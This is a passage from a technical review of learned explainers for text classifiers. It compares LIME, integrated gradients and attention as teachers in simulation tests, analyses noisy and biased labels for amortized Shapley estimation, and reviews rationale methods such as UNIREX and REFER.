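Attention may lead partly because a BERT student learns more easily from the attention of another BERT. Attention guidance suits marks that come from attention, but Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention also does well with joint tagging, and with a BiLSTM that has no attention mechanism. With the BiLSTMs, though, attention no longer has a clear lead, and layer conductance and integrated gradients do about as well.

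The BiLSTM column needs more caution. Marking random tokens raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the position code raised it by 6.3, which contradicts the paper's claim that such trivial explanations never beat unmarked training. In joint tagging, the position code does teach the student something useful, because the student can place the marks only by working out the label. Random marks teach it nothing useful, so perhaps any additional task steadies the training of a small network. Most of LIME's 6.0-point gain therefore does not come from its choice of words, and random marks are a fairer baseline than unmarked training.

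The rankings agree moderately across students and ways of training, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. Pruthi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 across different settings of one BiLSTM, but the ranks they print agree less closely. For example, layer conductance ranks first under one setting and ties for fourth under another.

The methods mostly disagree about which tokens matter, as LIME and integrated gradients did in THERMOSTAT. Two random selections of 10% of the tokens would share a tenth of their tokens. LIME shared 11% to 16% of its tokens with the other methods, and integrated gradients shared 24% with attention. Only integrated gradients and layer conductance overlapped much, at 49%.

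The share of tokens marked also matters. With 2,000 reviews and attention guidance, marks from integrated gradients gave 94.1% when they covered 5% of the tokens and 93.1% when they covered 40%. LIME's marks gave 93.0% at 5% coverage, slightly better than no marks, and 92.0% at 40%.

### A follow-up without the cut-off

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, repeated the test on IMDB with a small ELECTRA model as both task model and student. Attention explanations improved the student's score at all three training set sizes, but integrated gradients helped only at the smallest. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 reviews, students without explanations reached 81.7, 83.4 and 84.8%. Attention averaged over all layers gave 83.0, 85.7 and 90.1%, and integrated gradients gave 83.0, 81.8 and 84.2%.

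Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the cut-off may explain the difference. They turn all the scores into a distribution with a softmax instead of keeping only the top tokens, giving each token a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the scores run from −0.1 to 0.3, the most important token gets only about 1.5 times the weight of the least important one, so the student learns little about which tokens matter. They also used 10 steps for integrated gradients, against 50 in the original test. Integrated gradients' second place may therefore depend on such details. The follow-up didn't include LIME.

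The paper's main contribution is to train the explainer directly for this test. Training adjusts how much each of the task model's attention heads contributes to the scores, based on how well the student then simulates the task model. Students reached 91.5% with 500 reviews, without any attribution method as a teacher.

### Why LIME can come first in one test and near last in another

*Learning to Explain* concludes that L2E performs better when it learns from LIME than from its other teachers, although LIME led clearly on news items but not on SST. This result conflicts with the student test less than it seems to, because L2E's teachers did not include integrated gradients or attention, the two methods that did best in that test. The two comparisons share only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the embedding.

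Pruthi and colleagues' own results on a single classifier conflict more sharply. They also ran the deletion tests from ERASER, and LIME ranked first of the seven methods. Its comprehensiveness was 0.32, against 0.28 for attention and 0.17 for integrated gradients, and its sufficiency was 0.06, against 0.11 and 0.13 respectively. They attribute LIME's lead to the fact that it, like the tests, works by deleting words.

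That is probably part of the reason, but the tests also measure different things. The deletion test measures whether removing the marked words changes the task model's output on the same text, while simulation measures whether the marks help a second model predict the task model's output on other texts. Suppose a classifier calls one review negative because of a rare actor's name. Marking the name scores well on the deletion test, but it teaches a student nothing useful unless the name appears again. The reverse can happen in the two-word example. Marking only "great" gets a comprehensiveness of zero because "superb" remains, but a student can still learn from that mark that "great" is enough, which is true of every review containing the word.

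Random scatter in LIME's marks could also hurt its simulation results more than its deletion results. If LIME marks "great" in one such review and "superb" in the next, each mark has perfect sufficiency, but a student trained on both reviews sees inconsistent marks. LIME's marks were very scattered here because Pruthi and colleagues drew only two masked copies per token, or 500 for a review of 250 tokens. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that small changes in the number of copies produce markedly different explanations on IMDB when there are fewer than about 4,000. L2E used 1,000 copies for LIME, on much shorter news items. More copies might improve LIME's rank in the student test, though nobody in these studies tried it.

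High simulation accuracy doesn't prove faithfulness either. The task model classifies 93.5% of reviews correctly, so a student that learns to recognise sentiment will simulate the model well, and marks on ordinary sentiment words will help the student whether or not the model used those words. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that their version of the test is a good proxy for plausibility. Scoring students separately on the reviews that the task model gets wrong would help distinguish faithfulness from plausibility.

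Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test with people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with explanations, then guessed the task model's output on 20 reviews without them, in a set where half of the model's predictions were wrong. They guessed correctly 68% of the time after seeing explanations from LIME, 69% after explanations from attention and 75% after random explanations. The differences were not statistically significant.

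### Choosing a teacher

L2E's result is more relevant than the student test to choosing a teacher for an extractor that has to explain an existing task model. L2E scores networks trained on each teacher's labels and checks their marks against the task model. The student test scores the attribution methods' own marks, so it can't show how well an extractor would learn to reproduce them. The student test is the better guide when the marks will be used to train another classifier. FRESH fits neither case because its second classifier needs the extracts at test time as well as during training.

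Training an extractor to copy attention saves almost no computation, which narrows the choice further. Among the methods that take enough computation to be worth copying, integrated gradients has helped student classifiers the most, and LIME has done best in deletion tests.

A direct comparison would train the same extractor on each teacher's labels for one task model, using the same texts and number of marks per text. LIME would need enough masked copies for its marks to become stable, and integrated gradients enough steps for its scores to sum to the correct total. The extractors would then mark unseen texts, alongside their teachers and a random baseline. To avoid favouring LIME, the deletion tests should replace words in more than one way. The student test could use the extractors' marks in place of the teachers' to measure how much of each teacher's value to the student its extractor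 preserves.

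## Noisy and biased labels: amortized Shapley values and LIME

Anyone training an extractor on labels from a sampling method such as LIME also has to decide how accurately to compute each label. The same number of task model runs can produce accurate scores for a few texts or rough scores for many. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses accurate scores, while *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses rough ones. *FastSHAP* (2021) stores no scores and trains the student with a loss built from the definition of Shapley values. Rough labels can work surprisingly well if their errors are random, because the student averages those errors out, but it learns systematic errors as if they were correct.

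### Accurate labels for a few thousand texts

Yang and colleagues first measured how much estimated Shapley values depend on the random seed. Their task models were two BERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of Yelp reviews and one for MNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI. They explained 500 texts from each dataset five times with different seeds and computed the rank correlation between runs.

The table gives these correlations and each method's correlation with the final teacher, which averages over 25 random token orders. A Kernel SHAP sample is one masked copy of the text.

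| Method | Between runs, Yelp | Between runs, MNLI | With teacher, Yelp | With teacher, MNLI | Seconds per text, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | .04 | .06 | .12 | .17 | 1.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | .16 | .24 | .24 | .35 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | .37 | .52 | .51 | .60 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | .63 | .76 | .70 | .74 | 123 |
| Teacher, 25 orders | .84 | .75 | .84 | .75 | 184 |
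| Student | .76 | .77 | .61 | .42 | under 0.05 |

With 200 samples, two Kernel SHAP explanations of the same Yelp review shared on average only one of their top five tokens. Agreement fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

The student is a BERT model that, like the Empirical Explainers, learns the teacher's scores with squared error. Yang and colleagues had labels for 25,000 Yelp reviews and 9,815 MNLI pairs, and used 80% of each for training. The student's correlation with the teacher was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI. The teacher itself reached 0.60 on Yelp with three orders and 0.41 on MNLI with two, so the student ranks tokens about as well as a teacher that has hardly started. (The paper describes the student as less accurate than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples, but its own table shows this only for MNLI.)

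Noise in the teacher's scores explains little of this shortfall. Two runs of the teacher correlate at 0.84 on Yelp, so an explainer with perfect scores should correlate with one run at roughly $\sqrt{0.84}$, or 0.92.

The abstract's speedup of up to 60 times compares the student with Kernel SHAP at 200 samples, which is a much worse explainer on Yelp. The student is over 3,600 times as fast as its own teacher, and about 440 times as fast as using three orders would be. However, labelling takes 184 seconds per review, or about 1,280 hours for 25,000 reviews on one A100 graphics card. Yang and colleagues found that 5,000 training reviews were enough for good accuracy, which would take about 255 hours to label.

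Retraining the student with a different seed can change its scores. Scores from students trained on all the data correlated at only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI, and at 0.40 and 0.45 with a tenth of the data. Some of the randomness therefore now comes from training the student rather than from computing each explanation, and a user who sees only one student cannot detect it.

Yang and colleagues also combined the student with a few runs of the teacher. They add the student's scores to the results of $m$ random orders and divide by $m$, which in effect counts the student as one more order. Dividing by $m$ instead of $m+1$ inflates the scores but doesn't affect the ranking. With three orders, the correlation rose to 0.69 on Yelp and 0.53 on MNLI, about the same as the teacher alone with five orders. This seems a sensible way to catch words that the student has misjudged because they are rare,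 though it requires a few passes per token.

When the Yelp classifier and its student were applied to SST, the student's correlation with the teacher was about 0.50, compared with 0.46 for Kernel SHAP with 100 samples. A learned explainer can therefore keep some of its accuracy on a new domain, although both datasets concern sentiment. In a deletion test on the original datasets, the student was more faithful than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples but less faithful than Kernel SHAP with 2,000.

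### Why the student learns the average label

Covert and colleagues asked whether labels need to be this accurate in the first place. Write $a(x)$ for the exact scores of text $x$, meaning those the method would return with unlimited samples. Let $\tilde a(x)$ be the label from one run of the teacher, $m(x)$ the average of $\tilde a(x)$ over all possible runs, and $s(x)$ the student's prediction. For a single text, the expected loss splits into two parts:

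$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s(x)-\tilde a(x)\|^2 = \|s(x)-m(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde a(x)-m(x)\|^2 .$$

The cross term from expanding the square vanishes because $\tilde a(x)-m(x)$ averages to zero. The second part is the teacher's variance, which doesn't depend on the student. The first part is smallest when $s(x)=m(x)$, so the best student predicts the teacher's average output, even though it is trained only on single noisy draws.

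Now average over all texts and define four quantities:

- $\tilde L$, the student's mean squared distance from the noisy labels, which training minimises;
- $L$, its mean squared distance from the exact scores, which is what the user cares about;
- $N$, the label noise, or mean squared distance between a label and the teacher's average;
- $B$, the label bias, or mean squared distance between the teacher's average and the exact scores.

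Covert and colleagues prove that

$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}-\sqrt{B}\right)^2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}+\sqrt{B}\right)^2 .$$

The proof is essentially the triangle inequality. The term $\sqrt{\tilde L-N}$ is the typical distance from the student to the teacher's average, and $\sqrt{B}$ is the distance from there to the exact scores. The distance from the student to the exact scores can't exceed the sum of the two or be less than their difference. (The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends this from one text to the average over texts.)

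Training can bring $\tilde L$ down to $N$ at best. Both sides of the inequality then equal $B$, so an ideal student still has an error of exactly $B$. If the labels are unbiased, $B$ is zero and $L=\tilde L-N$. Since $N$ is constant, any change that reduces the noisy loss reduces the exact loss by the same amount.

Noise still makes training slower. For a linear student trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues bound the expected value of $\tilde L-N$ after $T$ steps by an expression of the form

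$$\frac{c_1 N_q + c_2}{T+1},$$

where $N_q$ is the label noise with more weight on inputs of large norm, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the inputs and on the size of the solution. Once noise dominates the numerator, labels with twice the variance need about twice as many steps for the same guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, though the authors expect the same general pattern. They also warn that extremely noisy labels could prevent training from working at all.

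The result assumes that the student can't memorise its labels. With one noisy label per text and enough training, a large network could reproduce every label along with its error. Covert and colleagues guard against this by keeping the version of the student with the lowest loss on held-out inputs. The held-out labels can be as noisy as the training labels, because their noise adds the same expected amount to every version's loss.

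The noise term also casts doubt on one of Yang and colleagues' figures. Two independent runs of their teacher on Yelp differ by a mean squared distance of 0.0066, which is twice the label noise, so $N$ is about 0.0033. On average, no student's squared error against fresh labels should be lower than $N$, but they report 0.0000045 for their student, less than 1/700 of $N$. That figure must be on a different scale from the others, perhaps because it includes padding. Yang and colleagues ask readers to treat rank correlation as the main metric.

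### A noisy teacher and a biased one

Suppose the exact score of a word is 0.5. Teacher A's scores average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Teacher B's scores average 0.7, a bias of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Noise $N$ | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Bias $B$ | 0 | 0.04 |
| Squared error of one label, $N+B$ | 0.16 | 0.0425 |
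| Squared error of an ideal student | 0 | 0.04 |

B is nearly four times as accurate as A for a single explanation, but A is the better source of labels. A's student learns 0.5, while B's student learns 0.7 no matter how many labels it is trained on.

A developer who compared the teachers by their students' loss on held-out labels would wrongly choose B, because a perfectly trained student of A would have a loss of 0.16 and a perfectly trained student of B a loss of 0.0025. The noisy loss is useful for comparing two students of the same teacher, but comparing teachers requires more accurate scores for at least a few texts.

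If the student averages over $k$ texts in which the word has the same exact score, its squared error is $0.16/k$ with A and $0.04+0.0025/k$ with B. With four texts, the error with A is already slightly smaller. But real texts are never quite the same, and a student that treats different cases alike introduces new errors, as in the review where Schwarzenberg and colleagues' student misjudged "tormented".

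A student can outperform a noisy teacher for the same reason, as L2E's student did when trained on Kernel SHAP. This does not apply to integrated gradients with too few steps, because all of its error is bias.

"Bias" here means only that a method's estimates differ on average from the values it defines. Permutation sampling, which averages over random orders, is unbiased in this sense. Kernel SHAP and LIME have some bias, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. A later section covers the distortions that remain even with unlimited samples, since the definition itself may not describe the task model well.

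### Labels from 512 samples

Covert and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a Vision Transformer as the task model. They divided each image into 196 patches and explained the prediction with one score per patch. The student started as a copy of the task model and trained on up to 9,469 images, with one noisy label per image. For 100 images, they ran Kernel SHAP with a million samples and treated the results as exact.

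When trained on labels computed with 512 Kernel SHAP samples per image, the student had about the same squared error as Kernel SHAP with 20,000 samples, about 40 times as many. The student's predictions were also more accurate than its labels at every label quality tested, and they remained more accurate on images outside the training set.

Training took much less computation than labelling. Fifty epochs used as much as 183 Kernel SHAP samples per image. When Covert and colleagues matched total computation by giving Kernel SHAP its default 2,440 samples per image and the student's labels 2,257, the student was more accurate at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images.

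This changes when training a student saves computation. L2E and the Empirical Explainers saved computation only for a user who wanted more explanations than there were training texts. Here, labelling and training on all 9,469 images took about 6.6 million model runs. Kernel SHAP would use that many to explain about 330 images at 20,000 samples each. A researcher with one dataset to explain could compute rough labels for it, train a student on them and use the student's scores for the same dataset.

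There is no direct evidence that the saving is this large for text. The attribution experiments use only image patches, and Covert and colleagues report no error bars because repeated runs would have taken too much computation. They also fine-tuned the task model on randomly masked images. An ordinary text classifier is not fine-tuned this way, so its outputs on masked text may be more erratic and harder to predict.

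Still, the theory suggests trying fewer orders on more texts. If one order gives a score with variance $v$, then averaging $n_o$ orders on each of $k$ similar texts gives a variance of $v/(n_o k)$. For the same number of runs, the noise reduction is therefore the same, but the student sees more variety. Yang and colleagues, who labeled 20,000 training reviews with 25 orders each, could have labeled 500,000 reviews with one order each. The gain might be modest, since they found that accuracy was already good with 5,000 reviews. Covert and colleagues leave open the best balance between the number of labels and their quality.

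### The most accurate labels gave the worst student

Covert and colleagues also tried labels from SGD-Shapley, which solves Kernel SHAP's regression problem with gradient descent. These labels had lower squared error than those from Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling, the other two sampling methods they compared. Yet the student trained on the SGD-Shapley labels did worse than the labels themselves on all four measures (squared error, two kinds of correlation and agreement on the sign).

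They attribute the result to the bias of SGD-Shapley, which earlier research had shown. Bias surely explains most of it, and the case looks much like teacher B. But bias alone would not make a student worse than its labels. A label has an expected squared error of $N+B$ and an ideal student has $B$, so the student must also have made errors of its own. When the labels contain little noise, even small errors can make the student worse than they are. If B's student predicted 0.72 instead of 0.70, its squared error would be 0.0484, already higher than the 0.0425 expected of a single label.

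The source of the bias may also explain the labels' low error. Gradient descent that starts near zero and stops early returns scores that are too small, and scores close to zero often have a low squared error. A label method may therefore look accurate by squared error only because its scores are small. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Kernel SHAP with 25 samples had a mean squared difference between runs that rounded to 0.00, although the rankings were almost unrelated.

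### FastSHAP: a loss instead of labels

The third option trains a student directly on Kernel SHAP's regression problem, without solving it for each text first. FastSHAP draws a text $x$ and a random subset $S$ of its $n$ tokens, runs the task model on the subset and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl(f(S)-f(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}s_i(x)\Bigr)^2 ,$$

where $f(\emptyset)$ is the output with no tokens present. It draws $S$ with a probability proportional to

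$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

leaving out the empty set and the full text. The scores also have to add up to $f(x)-f(\emptyset)$. One can ensure this by spreading any difference evenly over the tokens:

$$s_i \;\leftarrow\; s_i+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(f(x)-f(\emptyset)-\sum_j s_j\Bigr).$$

The two-word example shows why this correction matters. The only subsets left are "great" alone and "superb" alone, and the model outputs 1 for each. Without the correction, the student would learn a score of 1 for both words. With it, the scores must add up to 1, so they can be written as $0.5+d$ and $0.5-d$. The loss is then $0.25+d^2$, which is lowest at $d=0$, where both words have their Shapley value of 0.5. The loss cannot reach zero because scores that add up to 1 cannot fit both subsets.

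An optimal student under this loss returns exact Shapley values. FastSHAP needs no stored labels, but the task model still has to process new masked copies of the inputs throughout training. FastSHAP's loss uses only the task model's outputs on subsets of the input, although *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes FastSHAP as a network fitted to pseudo-labels derived from SHAP values.

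In the image experiment, FastSHAP and a student trained on noisy labels from permutation sampling had similar errors at every computational budget, though FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest. Both were far more accurate than running Kernel SHAP separately for each image. Covert, also an author of *FastSHAP*, and his colleagues prefer noisy labels mainly because training on them requires only an ordinary regression loss and works with any unbiased estimator.

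FastSHAP did much worse when Yang and colleagues adapted it to text, with correlations of 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. Two language models had to fit in the memory of one graphics card, which limited each batch to one text with 32 masked copies. Training was unstable and took three days.

Yang and colleagues argue that 32 copies make FastSHAP equivalent to imitating Kernel SHAP with 32 samples, which gives unreliable scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because using few subsets at each step adds noise to the training signal but doesn't change which scores minimise the loss. Covert and colleagues also used 32 subsets per step successfully. The tiny batches are a likelier cause, since they leave much of that noise in each update.

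Long texts may add to the difficulty. In the two-word example, an error of $d$ in each score raises the loss by $d^2$, but Covert and colleagues note that as the number of features grows, some errors barely affect the FastSHAP loss, so a low loss is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. Squared error on labels doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the error in the scores directly.

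### Why LIME's scores are harder to learn

Covert and colleagues repeated the image experiment with LIME and with Banzhaf values, and the results were less encouraging. A Banzhaf value is a feature's average contribution over all groups of the other features, with every group counting equally:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Most groups contain about half of the features. The experiment's version of LIME is similar because it draws masked copies uniformly from all subsets and applies proximity weights afterwards.

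In many images, half of the patches are enough for a confident prediction, so adding one more changes almost nothing and every patch gets a score near zero. In other images, a few patches matter a great deal. The overall size of the scores therefore varies greatly between images, with small values for most and a long tail of large ones. Shapley values vary less, partly because the values for each image must add up to the full change in output.

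The difference can be large, as extending the two-word example to ten words shows. If any one of a review's ten words is enough for a positive prediction, a word changes the prediction only when the other nine are absent. Its Shapley value is 1/10, the chance that it comes first in a random order. Its Banzhaf value is 1/512, the chance that a random group contains none of the other nine. LIME with equal weights also gives 1/512, and its proximity weights would shrink the score further. In a review with a single decisive word, all these methods give that word a score of 1.

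Squared error barely penalizes a student for failing to learn the first review. If it predicts zero for all ten words, its loss on their Banzhaf values is 10 × (1/512)², or about 0.00004. An error of 0.01 on the decisive word in the second review adds 0.0001, more than twice as much. With Shapley values, predicting zero for the ten words would give a loss of 0.1, so the student would have to learn them.

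The experiment showed this pattern. The student trained on raw Banzhaf labels had a lower squared error than its labels but did worse on the other measures, particularly the correlations that compare the order of the patches within an image. With raw LIME labels, the student also had a lower squared error and worse correlations than its labels. The student had learned the few images with large scores and predicted roughly zero for the rest, where it lost the order of the patches. Most people use an explanation to find the most important features, so a low average error does little to make up for losing that order.

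Covert and colleagues then divided each label by its norm, separately for each image and class, so that every label had a length of 1 and all images counted about equally in the loss. For Banzhaf values, the student's correlations rose above those of its labels, but its squared error became higher than theirs, and its agreement on signs was about the same. For LIME, the correlations improved only modestly, and the improvement was clear only when the labels were noisy.

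The repair has two drawbacks. The student no longer learns how large the scores are overall, so it can't distinguish an image where no single patch matters from one where a single patch decides the prediction. The repair also introduces bias, because the norm has to come from the noisy label. Suppose two patches have exact scores of 0.3 and 0, and the first is labeled correctly while the second is labeled 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. The label then always has a norm of 0.5, and dividing by it gives 0.6 for the first patch and ±0.8 for the second. The exact scores divided by their own norm are 1 and 0, but the student learns the average of the noisy labels, 0.6 and 0, which keeps the patches in the right order but understates the first score.

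L2E's ranking loss avoids the scale problem because it uses only the order of the tokens within a text. This may be a better reason to discretise LIME's weights than the one Situ and colleagues emphasise, which is that a regression student would fit the weights' random variation. With enough training texts, a regression student averages out that variation, but a few texts can still dominate its loss. None of these studies compared the two approaches on text, where long reviews full of praise would probably saturate in the same way as images of large objects.

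### Recent variants

More recent systems change the student's inputs as well as its training targets. *GRAIL* (2026) explains models of time series and trains a network on Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for features that come in groups. By average running time, the network is 33 to 257 times as fast as the full calculation. The network is convolutional and treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, so it needed an additional input marking position to produce scores that depend on position. Without that input, it converged to the mean of its targets, which minimizes squared error when a network can't tell cases apart.

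Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, present AT2, a method for finding which earlier tokens influenced a passage generated by a language model. AT2 learns to combine the attention weights from the model's attention heads, rather than predicting scores from the text alone, and is trained on the measured effects of deleting tokens. They report that it performs about as well as methods that delete tokens many times for each explanation, with much less computation.

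Unlike L2E and the Empirical Explainers, AT2 gives the learned explainer information about how the task model processed the new text. An unusual text can change the attention weights, and therefore the scores, even if no training text resembled it. AT2 requires access to the model's internals, which a user who can only query the model doesn't have. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also improved the model's answers in question answering by using the scores to remove less important parts of the context.

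## UNIREX and REKD: alternatives to imitating an attribution method

L2E, the Empirical Explainers and AT2 all leave the task model as it is and train an explainer to fit it. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) also trains the task model, so that the model's behaviour fits the explanation. REKD, introduced in *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel), still learns from a teacher, but the teacher is a stronger rationale extractor instead of an attribution method. Both can work without attribution scores as labels, but neither can explain a classifier that is already in use.

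### Fitting the task model to the rationale

In UNIREX, the task model reads the full text $x$, while an extractor scores the tokens and marks the top $k$% as the rationale $r$. Write $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ for the task model's cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The total loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x) + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}},$$

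where the weights $\alpha$ set the importance of each term. The two faithfulness losses are versions of ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\bigl(-m_c,\ \mathrm{CE}(x) - \mathrm{CE}(x\setminus r)\bigr) + m_c,$$

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\bigl(-m_s,\ \mathrm{CE}(r) - \mathrm{CE}(x)\bigr) + m_s.$$

The comprehensiveness loss falls as the task model does worse without the rationale. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.5 without the rationale. The difference in cross-entropy is −0.59, so with a margin $m_c$ of 1 the loss is 0.41. If the second probability drops to 0.3, the difference falls below −1 and the loss is zero. Without the margin, the model could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by getting worse on the reduced text.

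The plausibility loss $L_{\text{plaus}}$ is a token classification loss against human rationales. It is optional in principle, but a learned extractor depends on it. Choosing the top $k$% of tokens blocks the gradient, so the two faithfulness losses train only the task model. If the extractor is a separate network, it learns only from human rationales. The extractor can instead share an encoder with the task model, with a separate output layer for each. All the losses then train the shared encoder. Where there are no human rationales, Chan and colleagues use integrated gradients to choose the tokens and train only the task model.

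The extractor doesn't need many human rationales. Chan and colleagues included texts with human marks in every training batch, even when few texts had them. When only 0.5% of the SST training sentences (about 35) had marks, the extractors' scores still agreed well with human marks. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was about 75, compared with 83 to 86 when every sentence had marks.

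### Results on five datasets

Chan and colleagues compared these variants with other methods on SST, Movies, MultiRC, CoS-E (multiple-choice commonsense questions) and e-SNLI (SNLI pairs with human-marked words). All methods used BigBird, a language model that can read up to 4,096 tokens. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness, sufficiency and task score, in that order. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. The task score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the others.

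| Method | SST | Movies | CoS-E | MultiRC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | .119 / .258 / 93.8 | .134 / .219 / 95.3 | .216 / .378 / 63.6 | .162 / .222 / 69.8 | .308 / .414 / 90.8 |
| L2E | .012 / .009 / 93.8 | .000 / .026 / 95.3 | .005 / .010 / 63.6 | .007 / .042 / 69.8 | .009 / .036 / 90.8 |
| FRESH | .219 / .000 / 78.8 | .234 / .000 / 94.0 | .037 / .000 / 24.8 | .176 / .000 / 64.5 | .120 / .000 / 72.9 |
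| UNIREX, integrated gradients | .292 / .171 / 93.0 | .505 / .122 / 93.3 | .297 / .286 / 63.6 | .505 / −.071 / 66.2 | .330 / .383 / 90.3 |
| UNIREX, separate extractor | .319 / .167 / 93.8 | .283 / .216 / 94.3 | .293 / .321 / 62.5 | .135 / .165 / 67.5 | .335 / .346 / 90.5 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | .302 / .113 / 93.7 | .313 / .213 / 94.8 | .390 / .424 / 62.1 | .198 / .171 / 69.2 | .353 / .356 / 90.6 |

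Training the task model to fit integrated gradients improved both faithfulness measures on all five datasets, but lowered F1 by 3.6 points on MultiRC and two on Movies. With a shared encoder, UNIREX had higher comprehensiveness than plain integrated gradients on every dataset and better sufficiency on all but CoS-E, and its task performance never dropped by more than 1.5 points. FRESH has perfect sufficiency because its classifier receives only the rationale. This restriction lowers its accuracy by 15 points on SST, and on CoS-E it barely beats guessing among five answers.

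These comparisons favor UNIREX because integrated gradients used only three steps. Chan and colleagues chose three because running 50 steps throughout training would have taken too much computation. They also tested more steps on SST, where using 50 raised comprehensiveness from 0.119 to 0.265 and improved sufficiency from 0.258 to 0.199. UNIREX's lead in comprehensiveness over that 50-step baseline shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.05. UNIREX is still faster, since a learned extractor takes 0.9 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 95 milliseconds for 50-step integrated gradients.

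### Where the 32.9% comes from

To combine the measures, Chan and colleagues define the Normalized Relative Gain (NRG). For a measure where high values are good, it rescales a method's score $z$ to

$$\mathrm{NRG}(z) = \frac{z - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}},$$

where $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores of any method on that dataset. For sufficiency, where low values are good, the numerator is $z_{\max} - z$. The faithfulness NRG is the mean of the rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The plausibility NRG is the mean of two rescaled measures of agreement with human rationales, and the task NRG is the rescaled task score. The composite NRG averages the three.

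UNIREX with a shared encoder has an average composite score of 0.820, 32.9% higher than the 0.617 of the strongest earlier method with access to human rationales. That method is a version of A2R, a select-then-predict model that uses a second predictor, which is given the full text, to stabilize training.

UNIREX's gain over A2R comes entirely from the task score, where UNIREX averages 0.956 and A2R 0.194. A2R scores higher on faithfulness, at 0.678 against 0.529 when averaged over the datasets, and the two are almost equal on plausibility (0.978 and 0.976). The gain in task score matters, since a classifier that gets 21% on CoS-E is of little use, but it comes mostly from letting the classifier read the full text.

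The comparison without human rationales is closer to this report's subject. In it, UNIREX with integrated gradients has an average composite score of 0.653, about 9% higher than SGT, the best earlier method. SGT also trains the task model to make attribution-based rationales sufficient.

### How L2E did in this test

Chan and colleagues trained L2E on integrated gradients, which Situ and colleagues had not used as a teacher, again with only three steps. L2E scored higher than integrated gradients on the faithfulness NRG on every dataset except e-SNLI, averaging 0.450 against 0.310. The plain gradient averaged 0.456 and scored higher than L2E on every dataset except SST. On the composite, L2E averaged 0.556 and integrated gradients 0.528. Their task scores are the same because both explain the same unchanged classifier.

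L2E's raw comprehensiveness scores were between 0.000 and 0.012, while the four attribution methods (integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the embedding, and DeepLIFT) scored between 0.078 and 0.331. Removing the words that L2E marked made almost no difference to the task model. Yet L2E's sufficiency, between 0.009 and 0.042, was far better than the attribution methods' 0.107 to 0.448. On SST, L2E had the worst comprehensiveness of all the methods, which rescales to 0, and its sufficiency rescales to 0.974. Its faithfulness NRG of 0.487 is the mean of the two.

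An explainer can score zero on both measures if the text is redundant, as "great" does in the two-word example. It's hard to believe this happened on all five datasets. The sufficiency score averages over rationales of several lengths, down to 1% of the tokens, which is at most about one word of a typical SST sentence. Even the UNIREX variant trained directly for sufficiency lost 0.113 in this test, yet L2E apparently lost 0.009. L2E also doesn't seem to have found unusually informative words, since its agreement with human marks on SST was no better than that of random scores (an AUPRC of 44.8 against 44.9).

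If the masking had failed and the task model had received the full text every time, both measures would also be near zero. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, but it would explain the scores better than any property of L2E. The test is therefore equally weak evidence for and against Situ and colleagues' claim that a student is about as faithful as its teacher.

### REFER: letting the losses reach the extractor

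*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses nearly the same losses as UNIREX but also trains the extractor with the faithfulness losses. Because top-$k$ selection blocks the gradient, the method replaces it with a substitute. It makes the selection twice with the same random noise, once from the extractor's scores and once from scores shifted in the direction that should reduce the loss. If a token is in only one of the two selections, which one it is in indicates whether its score should rise or fall.

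On e-SNLI, this improved sufficiency to 0.059, compared with 0.356 for UNIREX with a shared encoder, while comprehensiveness (0.329) and the task score (90.4) stayed close to UNIREX's. The benefit on CoS-E is less clear. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini claim a 3% gain in composite NRG over earlier methods in their abstract, but in the detailed results REFER scores 0.808 when trained for both faithfulness and plausibility, just below the 0.813 of UNIREX with a separate extractor. They took the baseline scores from Chan and colleagues' tables and left out L2E, so they did not test L2E a second time.

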